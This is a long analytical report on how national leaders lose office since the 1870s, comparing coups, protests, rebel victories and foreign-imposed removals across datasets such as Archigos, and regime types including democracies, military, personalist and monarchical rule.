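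Archigos seems to use a narrower rule. Erich Honecker resigned in East Germany in 1989 and Slobodan Milosevic in Yugoslavia in 2000, both in the face of mass protests. Honecker voted for his own dismissal, because the Politburo traditionally sought unanimous votes. Gleditsch, who helped compile Archigos, and colleagues write that neither exit was irregular by its criteria.

If Boc's resignation were also classed as regular, coups and protests would account for 14 cases each. If the narrower rule removed eight of the 15 protest cases, protests would have removed leaders no more often per country-year than they did from 1919 to 2004. Only a review of all 15 cases could show how many depend on the broader rule, but the fall in military removals does not depend on it.

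Coders can also miss coups that are disguised as resignations. When the Zimbabwean army moved against Robert Mugabe in November 2017, a general announced on television that this was not a military takeover. The officers pressed Mugabe to resign, offering him a safe retirement and threatening impeachment if he refused. In Algeria in 2019, after weeks of mass protest against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, the army called for his removal under a constitutional article on presidents too ill to serve. He resigned the next day. Gleditsch and colleagues use these cases to show that officers now have good reasons to obtain a resignation. If coders record such resignations as regular exits, part of the decline in irregular exits is due to coups being better disguised.

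The same study suggests that protest has more influence than its share of irregular exits implies. Gleditsch and colleagues examined all leader exits and mass campaigns between 1945 and 2006. They included regular exits because leaders often resign before anyone can oust them. They argue that mass refusal to cooperate makes a country harder to govern and encourages elites to abandon the ruler. They found that large nonviolent campaigns threatened leaders more than violent ones did. For example, Ne Win ruled Burma for years despite many armed rebellions in its border regions, but resigned during the largely nonviolent uprising of 1988.

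Archigos is little help in finding such cases because it does not record why a regular exit happened. The introduction to *Regular Turnover Details*, a project that collects this information, calls the Archigos picture of political rise and fall incomplete for that reason. Until someone combines the two sources, it will be hard to know whether protest has replaced coups or has mainly produced resignations that look voluntary.

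### Irregular exits from 2016 to 2026

Any list for the years after Archigos ends is provisional. The table below separates fairly clear irregular exits from cases that a coder could reasonably classify differently.

| How the leader fell | Cases, 2016 to 2025 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Military takeover | Sudan (April 2019), Mali (2020 and 2021), Myanmar (2021), Guinea (2021), Burkina Faso (twice in 2022), Niger (2023), Gabon (2023), Madagascar (2025), Guinea-Bissau (2025) | 11 |
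| Rebel victory | Afghanistan (2021), Syria (2024) | 2 |
| Mass protest | Sri Lanka (2022), Bangladesh (2024) | 2 |
| Assassination | Haiti (2021) | 1 |
| Disputable | Zimbabwe (2017), Armenia (2018), Algeria (2019), Bolivia (2019), Kyrgyzstan (2020), Chad (2021), Sudan (October 2021), Haiti (2024), Nepal (2025) | 9 |

Djuve and colleagues say that regimes ended in Sudan and Algeria in 2019, and that the same arguably happened in Bolivia, where the military told President Evo Morales to step down. OEF Data Science recorded the coup in Myanmar. The other entries are widely reported events that this report classified by judgement.

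Most of the disputable cases are resignations under pressure from crowds, soldiers or armed gangs, but two, in Chad and Sudan, are not. According to the official account, Chad's president, Idriss Déby, died in 2021 of wounds from a battle with rebels. A military council led by his son then took over. In Sudan, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan arrested the civilian prime minister in October 2021. Burhan already headed the country's ruling council, so a leader lost office only if the prime minister was the effective leader.

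The table excludes failed coups, such as those in Turkey in 2016, Benin in December 2025 and Niger in August 2026, because the leader stayed in office. It stops at the end of 2025 because 2026 is not over.

The 16 clear cases amount to 0.9 irregular exits per 100 country-years, or 1.5 with all nine disputable cases included. The higher rate is more comparable to the 1.9 for 2001 to 2013, because Beger and colleagues also counted resignations under protest. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 32 irregular exits in ten years rather than 25. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the list may have missed some minor cases, so there is no good evidence that the rate has fallen further since 2013.

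Only one of the 16 clear cases, the fall of Omar al-Bashir in Sudan, happened before 2020. The other 15 occurred between 2020 and 2025, at a rate of 1.5 per 100 country-years. Choosing 2020 as the dividing line after seeing the list exaggerates the contrast, but even the 2020–2025 rate is less than a third of the Cold War average.

The move from coups to protest did not continue. The military carried out 11 of the 16 clear removals. If we include all the disputable cases and count only the ones in Zimbabwe and Sudan as military, the military still accounts for 13 of 25, compared with 14 of 40 in the earlier period. Protest and coups also overlap, which a table that allows only one cause for each exit cannot show. Soldiers overthrew Bashir after months of demonstrations, and in Madagascar an army unit sided with protesters before its commander took power.

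### Why irregular exits became rarer

There are four common explanations for the decline in irregular exits: countries became richer, elections spread, the superpowers stopped backing friendly coups, and coup leaders began to face penalties from abroad. All four changes happened over the same few decades, so their effects are hard to separate.

Economic growth can probably explain only a small part of the fall. Djuve and colleagues find that regimes are more likely to break down in poorer countries and in countries with slow or negative growth. But in their main model for 1789 to 2014, income per person would have to rise about fiftyfold to halve the odds of breakdown. Even in the period where they find the largest effect, it would have to rise sixfold, and the world did not become six times richer between the 1970s and the 1990s.

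Income also has no statistically clear relationship with coups in their results, although it does with uprisings. Their models compare countries within the same year, so they are better suited to explaining which countries are at risk than why the whole world became safer. Short-term growth more plausibly influences coups, since regimes were more likely to fall to one after a year of poor growth. That could explain when particular coups happened, but it would explain a lasting decline only if years of poor growth had become much rarer.

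The spread of elections fits the timing better. A politician or general who expects a fair chance of winning office at the next election has less reason to take it by force. Przeworski's finding that peaceful transfers become habitual would explain why the effect lasts. But the causation can also run the other way. Elections continue only where the army allows them, so a decline in coups for some other reason would also produce more elections.

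The end of the Cold War is the most obvious candidate for a sudden change. While the United States and the Soviet Union competed for allies, each had reasons to tolerate or assist coups that brought friendly governments to power, but they also protected friendly rulers from being overthrown. Withdrawing that protection should have made some rulers less secure, and Djuve and colleagues describe a series of breakdowns in long-standing autocracies in eastern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa as the Cold War ended. The calm period in their data starts only in 1995. The loss of superpower backing may therefore have caused more breakdowns at first and fewer later.

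There is more direct evidence that foreign penalties have made coups less common. Marinov and Goemans (2014), in *Coups and Democracy*, found that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most after 1991 were followed by competitive elections. The countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold elections after their coups. A coup leader who expects to face voters within a few years has less to gain from seizing power, and Marinov and Goemans argue that this helps explain why there have been fewer coups since 1991.

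A draft of the study, *Electoral Reversals*, tests the role of aid with data on more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. Greater dependence on aid made competitive elections after a coup more likely once the Cold War was over, but had no such effect between 1960 and 1990. One would expect this pattern if donors' demands mattered, rather than poverty or some other feature of countries that receive aid, because those features existed before 1990 too. It is reasonable to infer that officers anticipated what would follow a coup and attempted fewer, but the aid results do not test this because they cover only what happened after coups.

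Events since 2020 provide a rough test of the idea that coups became rarer because foreign pressure made them unrewarding. If that is right, coups should return where officers can ignore the pressure or satisfy it without giving up power, and both seem to have happened. The military rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger postponed elections and replaced Western security partners with Russia. In January 2025 they took their countries out of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc that had suspended all three. In Gabon, the general who led the 2023 coup held an election in 2025 and won it easily. But Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are neighbours fighting the same jihadist insurgencies, and soldiers angry about the conduct of those wars might have seized power regardless of donors' threats.

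## How foreign-imposed exits have changed since 1875

Foreign armies removed national leaders less often after 1945 than before 1939, so there was a decline even if the Second World War is excluded. Part of this decline may reflect a change in how governments remove foreign leaders. Archigos counts an exit as foreign-imposed only if another state removed the leader directly. If governments switched from invading to backing coups, the count would fall even if they brought down just as many leaders.

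### The 72 removals

Goemans and colleagues attribute 45 removals after 1918 to the threat or use of force by another state. Foreign actors also carried out 5 of the 13 unusual removals in a residual category, bringing the total after 1918 to 50. The other 22 of the 72 foreign-imposed exits occurred from 1875 to 1918.

Their article does not name the 72 leaders. The table below is a reconstruction based on their rule and well-known cases. The compilers may have coded some of these cases differently.

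| Period | Leaders removed directly by another state | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1875–1918, Central America and the Caribbean | El Salvador (1876), Honduras (1907), Dominican Republic (1916) | 3 |
| 1875–1918, First World War | Montenegro (1916), Greece (1917) | 2 |
| 1875–1918, elsewhere | Afghanistan (1879), Peru (1881), Burma (1885), Madagascar (1895), the two Boer republics (1900–02), Korea (1907) | 7 |
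| 1919–1938 | Hungary (1919), Ethiopia (1936) | 2 |
| 1939–1945 | Albania, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece, Yugoslavia, Iraq, Iran, France, Hungary (twice), Germany | 18 |
| 1946–1989 | Hungary (1956), South Vietnam (1975), Cambodia, Uganda, the Central African Empire and Afghanistan (all 1979), Grenada (1983), Panama (1989) | 8 |
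| 1990–2004 | Kuwait (1990), Haiti (1994), Sierra Leone (1998), Afghanistan (2001), Iraq (2003) | 5 |

The table contains 45 removals, 12 from before 1919 and 33 from after, and is therefore missing 10 of the earlier removals and 17 of the later ones. The published category for foreign force coincidentally also has 45.

Some of the missing 17 are probably rulers whom an occupying army installed and a liberating army removed, such as Vidkun Quisling in Norway in 1945. Others may be cases where the foreign role is debatable, such as that of Alexander Dubček in Czechoslovakia. Soviet troops seized him in August 1968, but he returned to Prague and kept his post until April 1969.

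At least 20 of the 72 removals belong to the two world wars, 18 of them to the second. The count for the Second World War depends on how a coder treats governments in exile. The leaders of Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Poland, Greece and Yugoslavia lost control of their countries, but their governments carried on abroad. If a coder regarded all seven leaders as still in office, the count would drop to 11.

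Only six of the removals in the table took place in Central America and the Caribbean, although the United States often sent troops there. Many of those interventions did not remove a sitting leader. In Haiti in 1915, for example, a mob killed the president before the US occupation began. Other countries also intervened in the region. Guatemala forced out the president of El Salvador in 1876, and Nicaragua forced out the president of Honduras in 1907. Archigos may also leave out Grenada, because the list of independent states it follows sets a minimum population.

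### The rate with and without the Second World War

The rates below assume the same numbers of states as the estimates for irregular exits. The figure for 1875 to 1918 is the published total of 22, and the later figures come from the reconstruction.

| Period | Foreign-imposed exits | Exits per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1875–1918 | 22 | 0.9 |
| 1919–1938 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 1939–1945 | 18 | 4.0 |
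| 1946–1989 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 1990–2004 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Between 1919 and 2004, date unknown | 17 | – |

From 1875 to 2004, foreign-imposed exits occurred at a rate of about 0.6 per 100 country-years. Excluding 1939 to 1945, when 18 of these removals took place, lowers the rate to about 0.5. If the 17 undated removals also happened during the war, it falls to 0.3. Between a quarter and a half of all foreign-imposed exits therefore happened during the Second World War, which took up about 5 per cent of the period.

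The Second World War raises the earlier rate so much that a fair test of the decline should leave it out. Between 1875 and 1938 there were at least 24 foreign-imposed removals, or 0.65 per 100 country-years. The table lists 13 between 1946 and 2004, or 0.16 per 100 country-years. Even if all 17 undated removals took place after 1945, the later rate would be only 0.37. The true later rate is probably much closer to 0.16, because 17 open removals of a leader by a foreign army are unlikely to have gone unnoticed in such a well-documented period.

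The fall in direct removals therefore looks real, but it may not have begun in 1945. The table has only two removals between 1919 and 1938, a rate as low as that of the Cold War. If that is right, direct removals became rare after the First World War, rose sharply during the Second and then became rare again. This is uncertain because some removals are undated, and if as few as ten of them fell between 1919 and 1938, the interwar rate would be as high as that of 1875 to 1918.

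No leader clearly belongs on the list between 2005 and 2025. In Libya in 2011, NATO aircraft bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but Libyan rebels captured and killed him, so his exit would be irregular under the Archigos rule. The best candidate is Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia. He lost an election in December 2016, refused to step down and left the country only in January 2017, when troops from neighbouring states were entering it. A coder could reasonably call his exit regular, because he had lost the election, or foreign-imposed, because only the threat of force made him accept the result.

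### Adding covert action

Archigos counts the overthrows of Mossadeq in 1953 and Allende in 1973 as irregular exits, although the United States worked covertly against both leaders.

In *Covert Regime Change*, political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke tried to count all US attempts to change a foreign government during the Cold War. She used records from the National Archives and several presidential libraries to identify 64 covert and 6 overt attempts. The covert methods include assassination, sponsoring coups and helping dissident groups. She argues that earlier studies missed the vast majority of cases because they looked only at overt operations.

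Most of these attempts failed. The list includes the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, for example, although Fidel Castro stayed in power. According to The National Interest's *The Dangers of Romanticizing Regime Change*, O'Rourke found that the covert efforts replaced the targeted regime 39 per cent of the time, or in about 25 of the 64 cases.

Adding those 25 to the 8 direct removals gives 33 for 1946 to 1989. This raises the rate from 0.15 to 0.6 per 100 country-years, close to the 0.65 for 1875 to 1938. Most of the apparent fall after 1945 disappears under this broader rule.

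But this comparison applies the broader rule only to the later period. Governments also backed foreign rebels and conspirators before 1939, and adding those cases would raise the earlier rate too. O'Rourke, however, counts only US operations, and adding Soviet, British and French ones would raise the Cold War figure further. Because both counts are incomplete, they cannot establish whether foreign powers brought down leaders less often after 1945. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that they did so less often by open force.

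It is also unclear how many of the 25 leaders would have stayed in office without US involvement. Chilean officers had their own reasons to overthrow Allende and might have acted anyway. Some of the 25 exits may have been regular, because a leader who loses an election to an opposition party with secret foreign funding still leaves by the rules.

Archigos has its own record of foreign support, which gives a much lower figure. Of the removals by domestic actors from 1919 to 2004, Goemans and colleagues mark 21 as having foreign support:

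- 11 by rebels
- 4 by the military
- 3 by popular protest
- 3 by other government actors

Even if all 21 happened after 1945, adding them to the 13 direct removals would raise the rate for 1946 to 2004 to only 0.42, so on this evidence the rate still fell.

O'Rourke's figure is probably the better guide to US covert action. Goemans and colleagues had to cover every country over more than a century, and they relied mainly on reference works, news digests and old newspapers. A secret operation may not appear in these until a government opens its files. They count four military coups supported by any foreign power in 86 years, which seems too few when O'Rourke counts about 25 successful operations by the United States alone in four decades.

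The choice of rule matters far less for irregular exits than for foreign-imposed ones. There were between 257 and 292 irregular exits from 1945 to 1989, so moving 25 of them into the foreign-imposed category would lower the irregular rate by about a tenth but quadruple the number of foreign-imposed exits.

### Why the lists of regime change differ

Alexander Downes, another political scientist, counts 120 imposed regime changes between 1816 and 2008, according to a Peace Research Institute Oslo review of his book *Catastrophic Success*. His total is not comparable with the 72 in Archigos or O'Rourke's 70 attempts, because each list counts something different.

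| | Goemans and colleagues | Downes | O'Rourke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1875–2004 | 1816–2008 | 1947–1989 |
| Intervening states | Any | Any | United States only |
| What counts | A leader's exit | A successful regime change | An attempt, successful or not |
| Coups by local forces with foreign backing | No | Some | Yes |
| Total | 72 | 120 | 70 |

Downes's count starts 59 years earlier than Archigos, so interventions before 1875 account for part of the difference between 72 and 120. He also includes cases where an outside power restored a previous regime. In Archigos, a restoration counts only if the intervening army removed someone the compilers regarded as the effective leader. Conquests probably add to the Archigos total but not to Downes's. When the Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, the Estonian leader lost office, but no separate state remained on which to impose a regime.

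Indirect removals seem to account for much of the remaining difference. *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, an article about the book by the campaign group World BEYOND War, treats US-backed coups as typical of the book's cases. It also gives Downes's totals for each intervening country: 33 for the United States, 16 each for Britain and the Soviet Union, 14 for Germany (including Prussia), 11 for France and 8 for Guatemala. The full list has 153 interveners for the 120 cases, so some cases must have involved more than one country.

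The reconstructed list above has only seven removals by US forces, alone or with allies: the Dominican Republic, Germany, Grenada, Panama, Haiti, Afghanistan and Iraq. Even if the list misses a few, the total is far below 33. A researcher who counts only invasions will therefore greatly underestimate how often the United States has helped to change foreign governments.

Downes's list is the best way to settle whether removals declined, because it applies the same rule before and after 1945. A researcher would need to sort the 120 cases by date, drop those before 1875, and divide the number in each period by its country-years. The published totals do not allow this because they group cases only by country. The 16 Soviet cases must all come after the 1917 revolution, but the US and British cases could date from before or after 1875.

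### Why open removals became rarer

Foreign-imposed exits may have become rarer partly because states largely stopped annexing each other. At least nine of the 32 leaders in the table who fell by 1945 ruled countries that the invader went on to annex: Burma, Madagascar, the two Boer republics, Korea, Ethiopia and the three Baltic states. Only two of the 13 later cases are similar. North Vietnam absorbed the South, and Iraq held Kuwait for seven months. Removals without annexation also became much rarer, so there must be other causes too.

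International law may have encouraged governments to hide what they did. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force against another state's political independence. Michael Poznansky's *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) examines the connection between this kind of law and secrecy. A review of the book by West Point's Modern War Institute cites a tally of 64 covert and 6 overt US operations between 1947 and 1989. We would expect such a gap if governments wanted to avoid openly breaking the rule, but covert operations are also cheaper than invasions and carry less risk of war with another great power, so the tally doesn't show that law was the reason.

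The risk of nuclear war is a third explanation. During the Cold War, an open attack on a government that the other superpower protected could have started one. The superpowers did remove leaders directly mostly in their own neighbourhoods, the Soviet Union in Hungary and Afghanistan and the United States in Grenada and Panama. But four cases are weak evidence, and both countries had intervened mainly near home before nuclear weapons existed.

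Governments may also have learned that removing a leader often gains them little. O'Rourke found that even successful covert operations seldom worked out as intended, because a new leader faces many of the same domestic pressures as the old one. Downes found that imposed regime changes tend to lead to civil war, the irregular removal of the new leader or conflict between the two states. There were no clear cases between 2005 and 2025, which would fit with governments having learned this from Iraq and Afghanistan. But governments had intervened before despite poor results, and neither finding shows that such results later held them back.

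### Maduro and Khamenei in 2026

Two leaders then lost office within two months. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him out of the country. On 28 February, an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, succeeded him, and Khamenei's successor also came from the existing regime.

Under the Archigos rule, both exits look foreign-imposed, because another state's forces acted directly. The successors' entries would probably count as regular, since Goemans and colleagues don't treat outside support for a new leader as imposition. Neither case would then be an irregular transition. Data on regime breakdown would also leave out both cases if the regime's rules for choosing leaders stayed in place.

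Any such coding is provisional because the public data end in 2015. Maduro's case is the simpler of the two. For Iran, a coder would first have to accept that the supreme leader, not the elected president, was the effective ruler. The rule also gives invasion as its example of a direct removal, and an air strike is not an invasion. However, the only separate category for assassination covers individuals acting without support, so it does not fit an operation by a national military.

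Before these events, the reconstructed list had 5 removals in about 6,130 country-years from 1990 to 2025, or 0.08 per 100 country-years. Adding both cases and the first nine months of 2026 raises the estimated rate by more than a third, to 7 in about 6,260, or 0.11 per 100. However, the 95 per cent intervals overlap almost completely (0.03 to 0.19 before and 0.04 to 0.23 after). The total for 2026 may also prove higher than two, because the year is not over and the count covers only these two widely known cases.

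At the old rate, the chance of two or more removals in any one year was about 0.9 per cent, and the chance of at least one such year in the 37 years since 1990 was about 28 per cent. The second figure is the relevant one for judging whether the rate has changed, because nobody picked 2026 in advance. Both figures assume that removals happen independently, which is doubtful here because the United States captured Maduro and also took part in the wider campaign against Iran. If one government's policy led to both removals, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

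The events of 1979 are a reason to be cautious about inferring a trend from a cluster of removals. Vietnam, Tanzania, France and the Soviet Union each removed a foreign leader that year, accounting for half of all the direct removals in the table between 1946 and 1989. Only two more followed in the next ten years, though someone calculating a trend at the end of 1979 might have expected many more.

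More cases would give stronger evidence of an increase. At the rate for 1990 to 2025, foreign forces would remove an average of about 1.4 leaders per decade, and the chance of five or more removals in a decade would be between 1 and 2 per cent. If foreign forces remove at least three more leaders before the end of 2035, in separate conflicts, chance will be a much less plausible explanation for the increase.

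## How exits differ between democracies and autocracies

Democratic leaders rarely lose office by force, but about a third of the autocrats who have left office since 1950 lost power to coups, revolts, rebels or assassins. The yearly risk of being removed by force is highest in regimes between democracy and autocracy.

### Democracies, autocracies and mixed regimes

Goemans (2008) estimated these risks in *Which Way Out?* for 2,130 leaders in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. He sorted regimes into parliamentary democracies, presidential democracies, autocracies, mixed regimes and transitional regimes, and gave the exact definitions in a separate file. His model estimates the risk of each kind of exit separately. When it estimates the risk of a coup, for example, a leader who loses an election drops out of the data on that day.

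The table shows the risk of forcible removal for a leader who entered office regularly and stayed at peace. Forcible removal includes both irregular and foreign-imposed exits, but foreign forces account for only 43 of the 477 cases. The yearly averages are calculated from the five-year figures.

| Regime | Risk in first year | Risk over five years | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 1.0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
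| Presidential democracy | 1.6% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Autocracy | 2.6% | 13.9% | 2.9% |
| Mixed regime | 4.5% | 22.8% | 5.0% |
| Transitional regime | 4.9% | 24.9% | 5.6% |

Mixed regimes are riskier than full autocracies, plausibly because opponents have some freedom to organise but little chance of winning office under the rules.

The five-year figures assume that nothing else ends the leader's time in office first. Most prime ministers leave within five years, so fewer than 5 per cent will lose office by force. Goemans also estimated the risk of a regular exit, and the two sets of estimates together suggest that forcible removals make up 3 or 4 per cent of exits within five years in parliamentary democracies, about 13 per cent in presidential ones and about 45 per cent in mixed regimes. The order of these shares is more reliable than the numbers, because the margins of error for regular exits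 are very large after the first few months.

The model also implies that autocrats almost never leave office by regular means in their first five years, which is hard to believe given how past autocrats have left.

### How autocrats lose office

*The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell 2018) lists 773 leaders who took power in non-democratic countries between 1950 and 2016. It counts a government as non-democratic if it does not fill executive offices through legitimate, contested elections. The paper's totals imply 709 completed exits.

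| How the autocrat left | Exits | Share of completed exits | Exits per 100 leader-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary resignation or handover | 378 | 53% | 7.6 |
| Removal by legal means, such as impeachment | 19 | 3% | 0.4 |
| Natural death or failing health | 61 | 9% | 1.2 |
| Coup | 149 | 21% | 3.0 |
| Protest | 31 | 4% | 0.6 |
| Rebellion | 28 | 4% | 0.6 |
| Assassination | 19 | 3% | 0.4 |
| Foreign overthrow | 24 | 3% | 0.5 |
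| All completed exits | 709 | 100% | 14.2 |

The rates are approximate because they assume 5,000 leader-years. For comparison, the data on autocracies in *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) cover 4,587 country-years from 1946 to 2010 and leave out countries with fewer than a million people.

Coups, protests, rebellions and assassinations add up to 227 irregular exits, or 32 per cent of the total. The true share may be higher, because the 773 leaders appear to include 93 placeholders who held office briefly for someone else. If all 93 left voluntarily, removing them would raise the irregular share to 37 per cent. The foreign total uses a broader definition than the one in Archigos, since it includes the overthrow of Mossadeq.

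More than half of the coups (83 of 149) replaced the leader but kept the regime. A forecaster who counts every coup against an autocrat would therefore overestimate how often a new group takes power.

The ways autocrats fall have also changed. *How Autocracies Fall* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) examines this using political scientist Milan Svolik's data for 1946 to 2008, which Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended to 2012. Revolts rose from 4 per cent of autocrats' exits to 12 per cent after the Cold War, according to their summary in Good Authority, *autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*. Coups made up as much as half of all removals in the 1960s and 1970s but later fell below 10 per cent, they write in an SBS article, *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*.

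Revolts rose from 4 to 12 per cent of exits partly because coups declined, which increases the share of every other type of exit. Suppose that 100 exits consist of 50 coups, 4 revolts and 46 others. If coups fall to a tenth of all exits and nothing else changes, about 56 exits remain, and the 4 revolts make up 7 per cent of them. The decline of coups can therefore explain less than half of the rise. The rest suggests that revolts became more frequent, although a fall in voluntary exits would have the same effect. Revolts accounted for a quarter of exits between 2010 and 2012, but that period includes the Arab Spring.

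### Why a regular exit need not be a free one

Many of the 378 voluntary exits would count as regular in Archigos, but few could have been ordinary election defeats, because these countries did not choose their leaders in free elections.

*Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015* (Licht 2022) describes a data set that separates the kinds of regular exit. One variable records how each leader left, and another whether the successor was an heir or a challenger. It also includes supporting information on political pressure and on caretakers without a political following of their own.

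The examples below show why both variables are needed. The classification is this report's and may differ from Licht's.

| Why the leader left | Who took over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Election defeat | Opponent | Jimmy Carter, United States, 1981 |
| Term limit | Opponent | Bill Clinton, United States, 2001 |
| Term limit | Hand-picked successor | Manuel Ávila Camacho, Mexico, 1946 |
| Pressure from within the ruling party | Party rival | Tunku Abdul Rahman, Malaysia, 1970 |

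Clinton and Ávila Camacho both left because their terms ended, but only Clinton handed power to an opponent. Mexico's ruling party stayed in office until 2000.

Licht points out that when a leader leaves office under foreign sanctions, the sanctions may have made no difference if the constitution had already fixed the date and everyone knew who would take over. An analyst who overlooks these details might conclude that the sanctions worked.

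A handover to an heir can still be democratic. When Britain's Conservatives replaced Margaret Thatcher with John Major in 1990, voters could still remove the party at the next election. To find out whether a country's rulers accept defeat, researchers need to know how free its elections are as well as who took over.

### Military, party, personalist and royal rule

Geddes and colleagues divide most autocracies into four types by who controls policy, appointments and the security services. They used Archigos and Svolik's data to calculate how often leaders lost office, and their own data to calculate how often regimes ended. Their rates for leaders exclude exits caused by natural death or foreign invasion but include regular exits.

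- **Military regimes**, in which officers rule together and can restrain the leader. Leaders lost office at a rate of 16 to 20 per cent a year, depending on the data, and 13 per cent of regimes ended each year.
- **Monarchies**, in which a royal family holds power. The rates were about 5 per cent for leaders and 2 per cent for regimes.
- **Dominant-party regimes**, often called single-party regimes. Leaders lost office slightly more often than monarchs did, and much more often than the regimes themselves ended.
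- **Personalist regimes**, in which one ruler dominates both party and army. Leaders and regimes fell at similar rates, because such regimes seldom outlive their founder.

Probably fewer than 8 per cent of personalist regimes ended each year. The median military or personalist regime lasted eight years, which implies that about 8 per cent of the two types combined ended each year. Military regimes ended more often than that, so personalist regimes must have ended less often.

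Coups explain only part of the high turnover in military regimes. Sudduth and Bell find that, compared with civilian dictators, military dictators had about twice the odds of losing office to colleagues within the regime and about twice the odds of resigning voluntarily. Monarchs had about an eighth of civilian dictators' odds of falling to a rebellion, a protest or a coup that changed the regime.

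Sudduth and Bell count any autocracy led by a current or former officer as military rule. Geddes and colleagues define military rule more narrowly, and class Idi Amin as a personalist ruler because he shut most of the army out of decisions. The broader definition produces more than twice as many country-years of military rule, so rates for "military regimes" from different studies may cover different countries.

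Personalist regimes were the most likely to end by force. Coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions ended more than 80 per cent of them and more than 60 per cent of dominant-party regimes, while most military regimes ended through elections or rule changes. One reason may be that personalist leaders have more reason to fight on than generals who can return to barracks. Of the personalist leaders who lost office, 69 per cent ended up in exile, in prison or dead, compared with 37 per cent of dominant-party leaders.

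### Income, earlier coups and war

Richer countries have fewer forcible removals. In Sudduth and Bell's model, doubling income per person lowers an autocrat's odds of falling to rebellion, protest or a regime-changing coup by about 22 per cent. They found no clear effect on coups within the ruling group. Goemans also found that leaders of richer countries faced a lower risk of forcible removal, but the statistical evidence was weak.

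*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021) estimates the risk that a democracy will break down, using several measures of democracy. One series uses Polity scores from the early nineteenth century to 2018 and counts a country as a democracy if it scores at least 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. On that measure, doubling income lowers the yearly risk of breakdown by about 35 per cent, and the risk of breakdown through a coup by about 42 per cent. The effect of income becomes unclear once Treisman adds a measure of state capacity, because rich countries nearly always have capable states and either income or state capacity could be protecting them.

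An earlier coup raises the risk of another, at least for a while. In Goemans's estimates, an autocrat who entered office irregularly had an 8.9 per cent risk of forcible removal in the first year, compared with 2.6 per cent after a regular entry. In mixed regimes the figures were 14.8 and 4.5 per cent. (His text once gives the 15 per cent figure for leaders who entered regularly, but his table shows that it belongs to those who entered irregularly.)

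The difference disappears among autocrats who survived three years. Their risk over the next two years was 6.6 per cent after an irregular entry and 7.3 per cent after a regular one.

Among autocrats who took power irregularly, Sudduth and Bell found that those who overthrew an entire regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who came to power through a palace coup or as an emergency appointment. They argue this is because a leader who has just defeated the old regime has shown potential challengers how strong his supporters are. This show of strength protects him less against an assassin or his own colleagues, and the protection fades as his coalition changes.

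Treisman's results for democracies depend heavily on the measure of democracy. With Polity scores, each earlier breakdown multiplies the risk of a coup by about 12. With two other measures, the factor is between 1.5 and 1.8, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated risk rises with all three measures, but using the factor of 12 in a forecast would be unwise.

Losing a war can affect a leader's risk of forcible removal even more than income does. Goemans estimates that a mixed-regime leader who took power irregularly had a 33 per cent risk of being forcibly removed within five years if he stayed at peace, but a 62 per cent risk if he started a war in his first year and lost it.

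### Rich, long-established democracies

In Treisman's model, a country with the income and political history of the United States in 2018 has a 1 in 2,500 chance of democratic breakdown per year. Germany's risk in 1932 was 115 times higher. Excluding foreign occupations, he found no democracy that had failed with an income per person above about $26,000 or after lasting more than 52 years.

These numbers are extrapolated from poorer and younger democracies, so they are much less certain than they look. The same method gives 1 in 1,400 with one measure of democracy, about 1 in 170 with another and 1 in 5 million with a third. Polity's coders decided that the United States stopped being a democracy in 2020. Treisman rejects that decision as inconsistent with their earlier practice, but if the coders are right, his model missed a breakdown two years later.

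A democracy can also break down without an irregular exit, because a sitting leader can end it while staying in office. On the Polity measure, sitting leaders carried out 49 per cent of all democratic breakdowns, for example by abolishing or manipulating elections.

About 20 rich countries in North America, western Europe and the Pacific have been democracies more or less continuously since 1950, which makes about 1,500 country-years. Two of their leaders lost office irregularly, both by assassination: Kennedy in 1963 and the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme in 1986. Neither killing brought a new group to power. This rough count gives a rate of 0.13 irregular exits per 100 country-years, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.5.

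None of these countries had a clear successful coup, partly because the group excludes any country that lost its democracy to a lasting dictatorship. The nearest case is France in 1958, when an army revolt in Algeria led to the government's resignation and parliament then voted Charles de Gaulle into office. Treisman leaves it out of his breakdown types because it fits none of them.

### Measuring regime type before the exit

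A coup can change a country's regime type. If a data set gives each country one regime type per year, based on its institutions in December, Chile in 1973 is a dictatorship. Allende's overthrow that September would then count as an exit from a dictatorship, although he was an elected president.

Classifying countries by their regime type at the end of the year can make democracies appear completely protected from coups. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 10 coups in 1,000 country-years of democracy and 40 in 1,000 of autocracy, and that every coup against a democracy installs a dictator. The correct rates are 1 and 4 per 100 country-years. Under end-of-year classification, the 10 democracies that fell count as autocracies, so democracies have no coups in 990 country-years and autocracies have 50 in 1,010, or about 5 per 100.

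The error is likely to be common in real data. Bjørnskov (2022) notes in *Coups and Economic Crises* that coups have caused the vast majority of regime changes since 1950, excluding moves to democracy.

The usual remedy is to use the regime type from the previous year, or from the day before the exit if the data allow it. The exact date can matter, as in Panama in 1951, when the president dissolved parliament and suspended the constitution before the military removed him. Under the previous year's regime type, this counts as a coup against a democracy. Treisman instead records that the president ended democracy himself, because he acted first.

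Hindsight can cause a similar error even when the dates are right. Treisman decided against using expert ratings of political polarisation partly because experts who know that a democracy collapsed will tend to remember it as divided. Hindsight could also bias their ratings of how democratic it was.

### Separating the spread of democracy from safer regimes

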